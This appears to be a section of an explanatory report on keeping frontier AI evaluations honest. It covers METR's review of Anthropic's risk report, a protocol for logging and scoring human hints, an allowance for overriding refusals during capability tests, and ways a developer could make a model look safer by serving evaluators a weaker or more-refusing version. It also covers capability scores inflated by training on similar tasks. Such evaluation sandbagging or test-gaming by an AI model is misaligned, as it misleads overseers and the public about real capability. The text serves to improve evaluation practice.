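METR's review is much better than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and was free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic on one important point, because it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

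METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It rejected Anthropic's own evidence, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

### A protocol for separating help from capability

Before an evaluation starts, the tester should decide which human acts to allow and how each one affects the score. The following rules suit a test of what a model can do alone:

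| Human act | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Restarting a crashed machine | Allowed, if the machine returns to its earlier state |
| Repairing a faulty tool | Allowed, if the repair reveals nothing about the task; the tester then reruns every task that used the tool |
| Overriding a refusal | Allowed in a capability test, with a separate count |
| Giving a hint or answering the model's question | Ends the unaided attempt; later success counts only as assisted |
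| Choosing among attempts | Allowed only if the report gives the number of attempts and who or what chose |

A tester can get two scores from one run by ending the unaided attempt at the first hint and then letting the model continue with help. The unaided score includes only what the model achieved before the hint. The assisted score may show what a person and the model could do together.

The log should record who acted and when, the type of act, and the exact words sent to the model. ARC Evals' record of the TaskRabbit run is a good example because it used different colours for text from GPT-4, the scaffold, the simulated browser and the researcher. Without the colours, the researcher's hint would look like GPT-4's own reasoning.

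Someone who didn't run the test should then read the transcripts. The reviewer should read every success, because a missed hint matters most there. They should also read enough failures to find broken tools that made the model look weak. If there are too many transcripts to read, a program can pick out every passage a person wrote and every point where the model suddenly changed direction.

A model that the tester can reach only through its developer's service needs further checks. The tester can ask the developer:

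- which version of the model it is serving, and whether that version will change during the test;
- whether any filter or person can block, edit or delay a reply;
- whether the tester's account gets different treatment from other accounts;
- who can read the test questions, and whether the company will train on them.

METR used an "assurance checklist" of this general kind for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. Sato, a METR staff member, said METR had redacted some of the checklist's details and specific wording, so outsiders can't fully judge it. He added that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions.

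Answers to a checklist still depend on the developer's honesty. The tester can check some of them by timing every reply and by repeating part of the test after release through an ordinary customer account. Refusals may differ between the test account and the customer account, so it is best to compare tasks that trigger no safeguards. Running the model on computers the tester controls, or asking for remote attestation of the program that answers, is a stronger check.

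### How five hints change a result

Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 tasks, or 60%, but the log shows that it solved five of the 12 only after a hint. It solved the other seven alone, so its unaided score is 35%.

If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can do 50% of the tasks alone, the hints have pushed the result over the threshold, although with only 20 tasks, chance could do the same. The developer might delay a release because of a tester's hints.

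The 35% may be too low, however, because the tester may have given some of the hints when the model was about to find the answer itself. Its true unaided score could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 60%. To find out, the tester should run all 20 tasks again from the start with no hints. Rerunning only the five hinted tasks would give the model a second chance at those but not at the eight it failed.

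The tester should also report hints that didn't work. If three of the eight failed tasks included a hint, people intervened in eight of the 20 tasks, an intervention rate of 40%. Counting only the hints that led to success would give 25%.

If a threshold concerns how much a model helps people, the 60% may be the more relevant figure, but only if those people could have supplied the same hints. A result obtained after an expert suggested which server to attack shows what an expert could do with the model, but may reveal little about what a novice could do.

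### How likely is covert help at a frontier laboratory?

People are very unlikely to be secretly writing a leading model's answers in large evaluations. If a test has 1,000 runs and the model writes 20,000 words in each, typing that text at 60 words a minute would take about 5,600 hours, which is a week of full-time work for 140 people. The typists would also have to be experts in every subject on the test and answer within seconds. After release, customers would quickly notice that the model was much worse than the one in the evaluation.

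Volume is weaker evidence against hidden human help when a test has only a few runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the UK institute's network took at least 5 hours 18 minutes each, or about 64 hours in total. A few skilled hackers could cover those hours, and they could let the model work and insert only an occasional instruction.

Other evidence makes it implausible that OpenAI's staff secretly helped. The institute had built the network itself, had not planted a route into it, and was using it for the first time, so the staff could hardly have prepared the answer. They would have had to find a new way in while hiding their involvement from the institute. OpenAI would also have been cheating to get its own product the highest risk rating, which brings extra restrictions as well as publicity.

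Help before the test is more plausible. Developers can tune a scaffold on tasks very similar to those in the test, or train a model on expert solutions to such tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the model's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, with its 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but the model may also have learned from what people had published about the older ones. In that case, some of the 100% reflects those people's work.

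Secretly making a model look safer would be easier than secretly making it look more capable, because it requires no hidden experts. A company could give the evaluator a version that refuses more often or has less time to think, and few employees would have to know. The company also has a clear motive, because a lower score can mean an earlier release and fewer safeguards.
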